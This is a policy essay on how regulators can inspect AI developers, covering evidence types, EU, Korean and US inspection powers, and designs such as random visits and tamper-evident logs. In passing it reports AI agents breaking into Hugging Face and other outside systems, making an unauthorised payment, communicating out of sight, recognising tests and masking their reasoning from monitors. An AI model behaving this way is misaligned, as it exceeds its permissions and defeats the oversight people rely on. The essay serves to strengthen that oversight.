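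Outside assessments provide only limited evidence of actual practice, because many of them grade documents. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for example, awards points for what Google discloses, such as the name of its web crawler. A company can score well by publishing a clear promise, even if it does not keep it.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated why OpenAI's models behaved as they did in the Hugging Face incident. They examined only that incident, after the damage was done, so they could not establish whether OpenAI followed the rest of its framework in its day-to-day work.

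### How fast someone can change the evidence

Staff at an AI developer could arrange some evidence on the morning of an inspection, but they would struggle to alter other evidence in a year.

| Evidence | How fast someone can change it |
|---|---|
| Who is on shift, what a dashboard displays, whether a monitor is running | Hours |
| Written procedures, staff training certificates, summaries of test results | Days or weeks |
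| Change histories, training logs, access records | Hardly at all, if the company keeps them securely |

A company that knows inspectors are coming can move ten engineers to the safety team and switch on a monitor that has been idle for months. These changes are real, but the company can reverse them once the inspectors leave. As with handwashing in a restaurant kitchen, inspectors can see the usual staffing and monitoring only if the company has no time to prepare.

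A change history lists every edit to a program or its settings, with the time and the account that made it, so it would show that someone switched on the monitor on Wednesday. Training logs record the data a run used, how it scored the model and how the model progressed, often over weeks. A fabricated log would have to match the saved copies of the model, the computer usage and the records of the staff who worked on it. Access records list which accounts opened the model's weights.

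A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. If a company records the fingerprint of the model it tests, an inspector can compare it with the fingerprint of the model on sale to check whether they are the same version.

"Kept securely" means that the people under inspection cannot edit or delete the records, for example because a separate system immediately receives a copy. Without this protection, an administrator can rewrite a change history in minutes. Firms also routinely delete logs to save space. At OpenAI, staff erased the agents' message board when they rebuilt the package service, although they were trying to fix a security problem rather than hide one. Agents can also interfere with the systems that oversee them, so the logs need protection from the models as well as the staff.

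Even an accurate record doesn't always identify who acted. When an agent uses a forged administrator credential, the access log may show only that an administrator logged in.

OpenAI was able to find the Medicare breach about two months late because the records of the June runs still existed, which shows how valuable lasting evidence can be. But that review covered "billions" of runs, far too many for people to read. If one run in ten million contains a break-in, an inspector who reads 1,000 runs at random has about a 0.01% chance of seeing one. Random samples work for plants because a large share of them may break the rules. Finding rare events in huge logs requires an automated search, and the inspector has to know whether that search works.

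### Models that recognise a test

A developer can run the right tests on the right version of a model, report them honestly and still publish a misleading result, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The best-known precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had software that detected emissions tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during them.

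Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test from clues such as the steering wheel, which hardly moves while a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test, so the cars passed for years. On the road it turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the higher emissions by measuring them with portable equipment on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted in September 2015 that the software existed.

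If officials had repeated the laboratory test, they would have got the same false pass. When the subject recognises the test, a back-check that follows the same procedure will repeat the first inspector's mistake.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Its training text includes descriptions of AI tests, and test tasks often look artificial. If a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will see misbehaviour in only 10% × 20% = 2% of their tests.

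*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use by asking them to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a group of people scored 0.92. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is probably a low estimate for today's best ones. But a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, and one that does notice may not change its behaviour.

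Another measure counts how often models notice, without being prompted, that they are being evaluated. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a study of Google's models, an automated rater reads each answer and decides whether the model was aware of this. The rater misses models that notice but don't write it down. Google's training run showed that models can stop mentioning things, and Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

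Some developers now discuss the problem in their own documents. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its tests for weapons risks. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its model had a limited capability for subtle reasoning about evaluation. Such an argument may not hold for the next model, so an inspector should check when the company last tested that claim.

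A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. The agents in ExploitGym knew they were being evaluated, and some found the evaluation's published paper and code online. Most already had the answer they needed but believed the grader would also check how they got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check. Volkswagen's cars polluted less in the test than on the road, whereas OpenAI's measurements suggest these agents did far more damage in the test than they would have done with the safeguards of its public product. Test results can therefore mislead in either direction, and an inspector needs records of ordinary use to know which.

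## The inspection powers AI regulators have now

An AI developer keeps the records of its ordinary work on its own computers, so a regulator can read them only if the law grants it access. The European Union has gone furthest in doing this, with one set of powers over AI systems such as chatbots and another over the general-purpose models underneath them. Only the powers over systems include a right to make on-site visits.

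### Visits to a company's offices

The right to visit comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and added Articles 75a to 75d to the AI Act. The regulation makes the AI Office the only enforcer for AI systems that run on a model built by the same provider or another company in its group. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. The AI Office also oversees AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

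National authorities still oversee some AI systems even when one company built both the model and the system. These include systems in medical devices and other regulated products, those that help run critical infrastructure and those used in courts. National authorities also oversee most organisations that only use AI. If a hospital uses ChatGPT, the AI Office oversees OpenAI and a national authority oversees the hospital.

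AI Office inspectors can enter any of the company's business premises in the EU. They can read and copy records on any medium, and seal rooms and files for as long as the inspection requires. They can also ask staff for explanations and record the answers. Unlike American workplace safety law, the article does not guarantee them private interviews.

Article 75a allows unannounced inspections because it borrows its powers from the EU's 2019 law on market surveillance, which governs checks on whether products on sale meet the rules. Inspectors must explain the subject and purpose of the inspection when they visit.

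Two other duties could still reveal the date. The AI Office must tell the national authority before inspecting, so more people could leak the plan, as China's drug regulator feared its own officials would. The AI Office must also notify a company when it opens a formal investigation. However, it may use its powers before then, when a visit is more likely to surprise the company.

The AI Office must ask a court's permission to inspect if national law requires it, and may also ask as a precaution in case the company refuses entry. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and can ask why the AI Office suspects a violation. But the judge can't demand the case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the AI Office's decision to inspect was lawful. If a company obstructs the visit, national authorities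 must help, with the police if necessary.

### Refusing costs more than misleading

A company that defies an inspection decision can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for obstructing a competition inspection is 1% of turnover. The AI Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with a yearly turnover of 7.3 billion euros, or 20 million a day, the penalty could reach 1 million euros a day.

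The fine for a misleading reply to an AI Office request for information is lower, at up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover. Suppose a company faces a fine of 3% of turnover if the AI Office proves a violation, and a misleading reply would cut the chance of proof from 60% to 20%. The reply cuts the company's expected fine for the violation by 0.4 × 3% = 1.2% of turnover, which is more than the maximum fine for sending it. The incentive to mislead is weaker if the AI Office can visit the company and compare the reply with the original records.

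The AI Office can also order a company to keep its data and documents. The order protects only what still exists when it arrives.

When the AI Office finds that a company broke the rules, it must publish the finding, the company's name and any fine. It may also recover the full cost of its work from the company, which has no say in who inspects it. Fines go to the EU's general budget, so the AI Office does not profit from them.

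### What a visit can reach

Inspectors can enter premises only in the EU, but the largest American developers do much of their research and training in the United States. An inspector in OpenAI's Dublin office may find lawyers and sales staff but few of the people who train its models. Mistral, which has its headquarters in Paris, is much more exposed to a physical search.

Remote inspections may matter more for American companies. The AI Office can order both remote inspections and visits, and a company faces the same penalties for refusing either. The FDA has asked for a similar power to require video tours of drug plants. Article 75a doesn't restrict remote inspections to computers in the EU, although no court has yet decided how far they can go.

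For now, inspectors also have few rules to check. The Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, inspectors can mostly check whether a company obeys the bans on certain practices and tells people when they are dealing with AI.

### Models can be tested, but not visited

The AI Office has been able to enforce Articles 91 to 93, which cover general-purpose models, since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as designed to escalate. The AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate the model itself under Article 92, and require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market under Article 93. A company can avoid the Article 93 measures by offering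 commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

None of the three articles lets inspectors enter an office, seal a room or search for documents. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through programming interfaces, other technical means and source code. It also lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The dialogue could include a visit if the company agrees.

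The most important rules on dangerous abilities, such as the duty to assess and reduce severe risks, apply to models. An inspector may therefore be able to enter a building to check whether a chatbot tells users it is a machine, but not to check whether the company ran the safety tests it described.

It is unclear whether the AI Office could use a visit about the chatbot to collect evidence about the model. Article 75a lets the AI Office use information only for the purposes of the AI Act, which contains the rules for both. But the visit must concern the AI system, and the regulation includes a warning that the AI Office should not use one power to get around the limits on a related one. A company would probably challenge such evidence in court.

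The company also gets notice of an evaluation. The AI Office must first consult a board of national representatives. To check compliance, it must show that the documents it requested were not enough, but it can evaluate a model for severe risks without showing this. It then sends the company a decision with a deadline, so the company has time to switch on a monitor that was not running.

### The same access as an employee

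*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Evaluators can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, which can include the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. They can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with the model. The company must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can specify how fast the model has to respond, so that a slow connection doesn't disrupt the tests.

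Employee-level access would let evaluators see how a model behaves without the protections that customers get. OpenAI was running its agents without those protections before they broke into Hugging Face.

The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the company could read the evaluators' questions, work out what they suspect, and train the model to do well on those questions.

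Switching off the logs removes records that could later show whether the evaluators ran the tests properly or damaged something, so the evaluators should keep their own records, which a second team could check. The company may also object that it needs logs to detect intruders. Under the regulation, the Commission decides how much logging to turn off.

It is less certain which models the AI Office can evaluate. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A company may use its most capable model internally for months, and could argue that the AI Office has no right to evaluate it during that time.

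### Who does the evaluating

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. They can come from a standing list, an open call or the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent specialists, mostly from universities. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, panel members serve renewable 24-month terms.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the past 12 months. Contracts with any developer count, because an evaluator might be lenient with one company to please another, or harsh on a client's rival. The Commission must also consider whether it has hired the expert before.

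Under the rules, the Commission must weigh these ties, but they do not automatically exclude anyone. This flexibility is practical because few people outside the companies know how to test the most capable models, and many of those who do probably learned by working with a developer. Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

The company can object to an expert, but its objection ends the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

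The AI Office has few people to do or supervise this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, counted 40 working on AI safety. The campaign group Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If one evaluation took six people two months, a unit of 36 could complete at most 36 a year, and only if its staff did no other work, such as reading the reports that companies send.

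### Fines and emergency orders

The maximum fine for models is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The same cap applies whether a company breaks its duties, refuses access or sends misleading information. In the earlier example, a misleading reply saved an average of 1.2% of turnover. Under the model rules, a company would lose by sending that reply if the Commission had more than a 40% chance of discovering the deception and imposed the full 3% fine.

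Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. It must impose the fine within five years of the violation, or of the day the violation stops if it is continuing. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, normally up to a total of ten years.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. If it finds an apparent violation that risks serious damage to health, safety or the public interest, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates. It cannot use this power to stop the training of the next model.

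### What the AI Office has used so far

By early December 2026, the AI Office had publicly used only the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the right to enforce the rules. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of these companies, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were headed "Simple request for information".

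Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told journalists that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security, the access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

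The most serious case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the office asked in November for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

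The answers can include only incidents that the companies noticed, and the AI Office has not said that it will check them against the logs. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell similarly argue that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as test results and computing use. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

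*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

The companies may have a legal defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, and the break-ins happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as deliberate trials outside a laboratory, which doesn't describe an accidental escape well, even one that reached Hugging Face's servers. It may also matter whether the models involved were already on sale.

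The Commission also plans to give more trust to companies that signed its code of practice and to ask more of those that did not, such as Meta. This is a weak basis for targeting, because a signature is only a promise to follow the code. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed. Short and Toffel's study of American factories found that companies with poor records were the least likely to keep such promises.

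The AI Office can also get information through the channels it has opened for complaints, for companies that build on others' models and for whistleblowers. An employee who reports that the company skipped a test could direct inspectors to the right log, as a defector's information helped inspectors in Iraq.

### National authorities in the EU

Under the 2019 law, member states' market surveillance authorities can already make unannounced visits, buy products under a false identity and take those products apart. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act will let them read the provider's documents and training data. They will have access to source code only if it is necessary and checks based on the documents and data have failed.

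By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 EU member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, according to a parliamentary briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). In the other 19, the law may allow unannounced visits without any body yet being responsible for making them.

Data protection authorities have older and better-tested powers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, they can demand information, carry out audits and get access to premises and computers, following national procedure. Refusing access can bring a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office's maximum fine for the same refusal is lower.

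A data protection authority has acted quickly against an AI developer without inspecting a laboratory. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks while it made changes.

But these authorities look for misuse of personal data. They could ask who opened a database of users' conversations, and the access logs might incidentally reveal a runaway AI agent. They have no mandate to check whether a company tested if its model would help users with weapons. Christoph also notes that critics accuse some of them of having too few resources and applying the law inconsistently, which is one reason the EU made the Commission directly responsible for general-purpose models.

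### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also allows physical inspections. If the science ministry discovers or suspects a violation, or receives a complaint, it can demand documents and send officials into a company's offices to examine its books and other materials. The ministry can then order the company to stop or correct the violation.

The usual rules for Korean administrative investigations require written notice seven days ahead, which gives companies time to prepare for routine visits. Officials can skip the notice if they think a company would destroy evidence.

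The maximum administrative fine under the Korean law is 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 dollars, which is tiny for a large company. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year in which it would not impose fines and would limit investigations to exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. The law gives officials a clearer right of entry than the EU's rules for models, but a company risks much less by ignoring it.

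### Laws that rely on reports

California and New York require AI developers to publish safety information and report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, describe their tests when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

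Under SB 53, it is illegal for a company to break its published framework. But the law doesn't provide for inspections to check compliance, and it doesn't require an outside audit. The attorney general can investigate and sue, but must first have a reason to suspect a violation. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly audits.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a company has a 5% chance of being caught skipping a promised test, the expected penalty is at most $50,000, much less than a year's pay for one engineer. A lawsuit would also damage the company's reputation, which may worry it more.

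The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal hurt nobody, so a similar one in California might not have to be reported at all.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to resemble the California law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish yearly reports. That department already examines banks, so it has staff who know how to compare a company's files with its claims. But the Act gives the new office no express right to enter a laboratory or test a model.

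### Auditors by New Year

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

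The auditors will therefore start work a month before anyone has settled what good controls look like. Each company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment, and the published outline of the accord includes no lottery, central fund or back-checks. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that missed the deadline would face no legal penalty, though it would face awkward questions from the White House and the press.

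### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

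Evaluators inside the laboratory would resemble the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They could see whether staff run the monitors on an ordinary day, which a Commission evaluator who arrives after a formal decision can't. The power to block training would also cover models that no customer has used yet, where the EU's powers are weakest.

Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies bending regulation to serve themselves. Anthropic could benefit, because a large company can absorb the cost of assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer. But the plan applies to the most advanced laboratories, including Anthropic, and a waiting period would slow the leaders more than those behind them.

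Capture could also happen after the law passes, if the evaluators come to side with the company. This risk depends on who appoints and pays them, how long they stay and who they report to.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Notice | Access | Who inspects | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, AI systems | None required | EU premises, records, staff explanations; remote inspection | AI Office, with national help | 3% of turnover for refusing, 7% for banned practices; daily penalties |
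| EU AI Office, general-purpose models | Decision with a deadline | Documents; the model, up to employee level; no right to enter premises | AI Office or experts it appoints | 3% of turnover; removal from the market |
| EU market surveillance authorities | None required | Business premises and products; documents and data for high-risk systems once those rules apply | National officials | Set nationally, up to 3% for most violations and 7% for banned practices |
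| EU data protection authorities | Depends on national law | Premises, computers and personal data | National officials | 4% of turnover; ban on processing |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Normally seven days | Offices, books and materials, after a suspicion or complaint | Science ministry officials | 30 million won |
| California's SB 53 | No inspections | Published frameworks and incident reports | Nobody; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
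| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No inspections specified | Published frameworks and incident reports | A state office reviews reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Auditors the companies hire | None in law |
| Amodei's proposal | Evaluators permanently present | Inside the laboratory | Evaluators, with government power to block training | Not law |

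## How to inspect AI developers

Nobody has run an experiment on how to inspect AI developers. Any design has to draw on inspections of kitchens, nursing homes, factories and nuclear plants, so we can only infer that each part would work for AI developers, even if the evidence for it is strong in its original setting.

The biggest difference is the number of firms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, estimates that five to ten American companies build the most advanced AI systems. A regulator overseeing eight companies doesn't need a risk score, because it can visit them all, and its inspectors can get to know each one over several years. But each company can also afford a team whose only job is to prepare for inspections, and officials may hesitate to punish a firm that is hard to replace.

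The last column here is a judgement, since no data exist to test it.

| Design choice | Evidence behind it | How well it probably carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Announce reviews of organisation and documents | Dutch nursing homes | Fairly well, though the Dutch study was small and exploratory |
| Give no notice for checks of conduct and live systems | Las Vegas kitchens | Well, because staff can change software settings faster than they can clean a kitchen |
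| Add random dates to the fixed cycle | American nursing homes and pollution monitors | Well for staffing and monitoring; less needed for records that nobody can alter |
| Let inspectors choose records, staff and model version | Iraq before 1991 | Well, because a large company has many places to overlook |
| Use resident inspectors and rotate them | Nuclear plants and Florida restaurants | Uncertain, because no experiment has tested rotation of residents |
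| Pay centrally and back-check | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Well for payment; less well for a lottery among very few evaluators |
| Publish a ladder of penalties | American air-pollution enforcement | Uncertain, because a few large firms may each bargain with the regulator |

### Visits with and without notice

The regulator can decide whether to announce a visit by asking how quickly the company could change what inspectors want to see. Inspectors who want to know who can stop a release, or how incident reports reach senior managers, need the right people and files to be available, so an announced review once a year would suit that work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes assessing a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring software settings continuously.

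Inspectors should give no notice when they check whether a monitor is running, which model staff are using or which safeguards apply to agents inside the company. Las Vegas restaurants improved their inspection results with little more than an hour's warning. An engineer can switch on a monitor in seconds, and one message in the company's chat can alert every team, so arriving unannounced may not be enough.

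One possible remedy is a program that copies the relevant settings to the regulator every hour. Inspectors could look at the copies at any time, and the company couldn't tell from the hourly requests when they were looking. This approach has no track record with AI developers.

These checks need to cover models that customers have never used. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for audits that examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier system elsewhere.

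### Random dates and the chance of catching a lapse

The regulator can keep its yearly review and add unannounced visits on random dates. Each morning, a computer could separately give each company a 4 in 365 chance of a visit that day, which averages four visits a year. Nobody could leak a date in advance because it wouldn't be chosen until that morning. With eight companies, two visits would fall on the same day roughly once a year, so the regulator would rarely need extra teams.

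Suppose a company switches off a monitor for a while and then switches it on again. If visits arrive at random at a rate of λ a year and the lapse lasts d years, then:

chance that a visit falls within the lapse = 1 − e^(−λd)

The formula multiplies together the chances of no visit on each day. At four visits a year, the chance that a lapse of 36.5 days (a tenth of a year) goes unvisited is about (1 − 4/365)^36.5, or 67%, so the chance of at least one visit during the lapse is about 33%.

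If the company keeps secure logs for 180 days, inspectors can still see the lapse for 180 days after it ends. The window grows to 216.5 days, or 0.593 years, and the chance of detection rises to 1 − e^(−4 × 0.593), or 91%.

| Random visits a year | No logs | Logs kept 180 days | Logs kept a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% | 67% |
| 4 | 33% | 91% | 99% |
| 12 | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

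Inspectors who visit once a year and review a year of logs catch about as many lapses as inspectors who visit monthly without logs. Logs are probably cheaper than eleven extra visits, but they reveal a lapse only after it has happened, perhaps months later, while inspectors who visit during a lapse can stop it.

The calculation assumes that the company can't guess the dates, that the timing of visits doesn't depend on the lapse, that the logs are complete, and that inspectors always notice a lapse they could see. The last assumption is too generous. If inspectors have only a 50% chance of noticing the lapse on each visit, the effective rate falls to two visits a year, and detection with 180 days of logs drops from 91% to 69%. The 69% figure also assumes that missing the lapse on one visit doesn't make inspectors more likely to miss it on the next. If they use a search tool that can't recognise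 the problem, for example, they will miss it every time.

If staff know the inspection date and there are no logs, inspectors have almost no chance of finding a fault that can be fixed quickly, because staff will fix it before the visit. With secure logs, an inspector who comes on a fixed date every three months and reads the past 180 days of logs will cover every logged lapse, even though the company knew the date. Inspectors should therefore read the logs at fixed intervals shorter than the retention period. They can use random visits to check things that leave no lasting trace, such as how many people are working on safety or whether anyone responds to an alert.

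### How long to keep logs, and how to protect them

OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, and about three months to discover another agent's cryptocurrency payment. Logs kept for 180 days would have covered both. But a company may sell a model for longer than that, and inspectors may need to check long afterwards how the company trained and tested it.

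A sensible compromise is for developers to keep full transcripts of agents' work for 180 days, and smaller records for as long as the model is in use. The smaller records would cover settings, test results, access to the weights and the model's digital fingerprint. These periods are a judgement, and privacy law may require developers to delete transcripts sooner if they contain customers' conversations.

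Secure logs also have to be tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can change them without leaving a sign. A common method uses digital fingerprints:

1. Each new log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it.
2. If someone alters an entry from March, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry. To hide this, they would have to rewrite every later entry too.
3. Each evening, the company sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator.
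4. An inspector who reads the log months later recalculates the chain and checks that it produces the code the regulator received.

The nightly code doesn't reveal what the log contains, so the company can send it without giving away secrets. But the chain can't be used to detect events that nobody logged, or entries that were false from the start.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking for unrecorded activity through compute accounting, which compares a company's computing power with what it says it used the power for. Suppose a company's chips can do 100 units of work in a month, and its logs account for 90. Either the chips were idle for the other 10 or the company ran something it did not record. Brundage and colleagues warn that this accounting is hard to do well, so inspectors should treat a gap as a reason to ask questions.

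Inspectors also need to test their search tools. They could add 100 invented break-ins to a copy of the logs and count how many the tool finds. If it finds 60, it probably misses many real break-ins too, particularly those unlike the invented ones.

### Letting inspectors choose

A company that chooses what inspectors see will probably show them its best work, even if it doesn't mean to deceive them. Suppose it made 40 training runs and accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning in two of them, as Google did in one. If inspectors check ten runs at random, they have a 44% chance of finding at least one with the error. But a program could check the scoring settings for all 40 runs, because they are short files. Random samples are more useful for work that a person has to read, such as the discussion that led to a release.

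Inspectors should also choose whom to interview from a full list of current and recently departed staff, and question them in private. They could ask people at several levels about the same event. At OpenAI, one team noticed the agents' forbidden messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board. Separate interviews might have revealed that gap, although this is a guess made in hindsight.

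Inspectors must test the model that is in use. A matching fingerprint shows that the weights are the same, but a company can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, for instance by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. Inspectors should therefore compare the settings as well, and keep checking them after the test.

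Inspectors need to test the model both with and without its safeguards. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, explains that tests without safeguards show what the model can do, while tests with them show the risk that remains. It also cites a 2025 test by the evaluation organisation METR, which had limited information about the model and whose set-up could not rule out deliberate underperformance.

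Many outside testers still get far less access. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), they often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they can't finish thorough tests before release. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on the testers' questions without permission. They also suggest planting distinctive data in the tests, which could later reveal whether a model had trained on them.

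### Evaluators with desks in the building

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, citing the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Ough's *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (2026) reported that the evaluators would get desks and badges and could publish their key findings without editorial control. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members and uses company equipment.

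At least one evaluator with private data has been willing to disagree with an AI developer in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that the arrangement does not guarantee that an assessor can publish its evidence. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on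 the redacted material.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, since Anthropic is competing for customers and preparing to sell shares.

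A resident inspector with legal powers would answer part of this criticism, because the company could not revoke the access. Leicht, a policy writer, imagines a few people from an outside organisation who read the company's internal chat, sit in its cafeteria, look through logs and ask to talk to executives. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* describes government supervision as combining strong powers to gather information with discretion to act on it. Anthropic's evaluators have much of the information but can't impose consequences.

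Resident inspectors can become friends with the people they inspect, and the law does not prevent this. The regulator could place at least two at each company and replace them at different times, so that one always knows the systems and another sees them afresh. Nuclear inspectors stay for up to seven years. Three years might suit AI companies better, because knowledge of their tools goes out of date sooner, but nobody has tested either limit.

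### Payment and second looks

The Gujarat experiment suggests that a company should not choose or pay its auditor. Brundage and colleagues also worry that an evaluator may soften a report to keep its access or win the next contract, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. They wanted the industry to make progress on other ways of paying evaluators by the end of 2026.

Under the White House accord, each company still hires its own auditor. The companies have also set a January date for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

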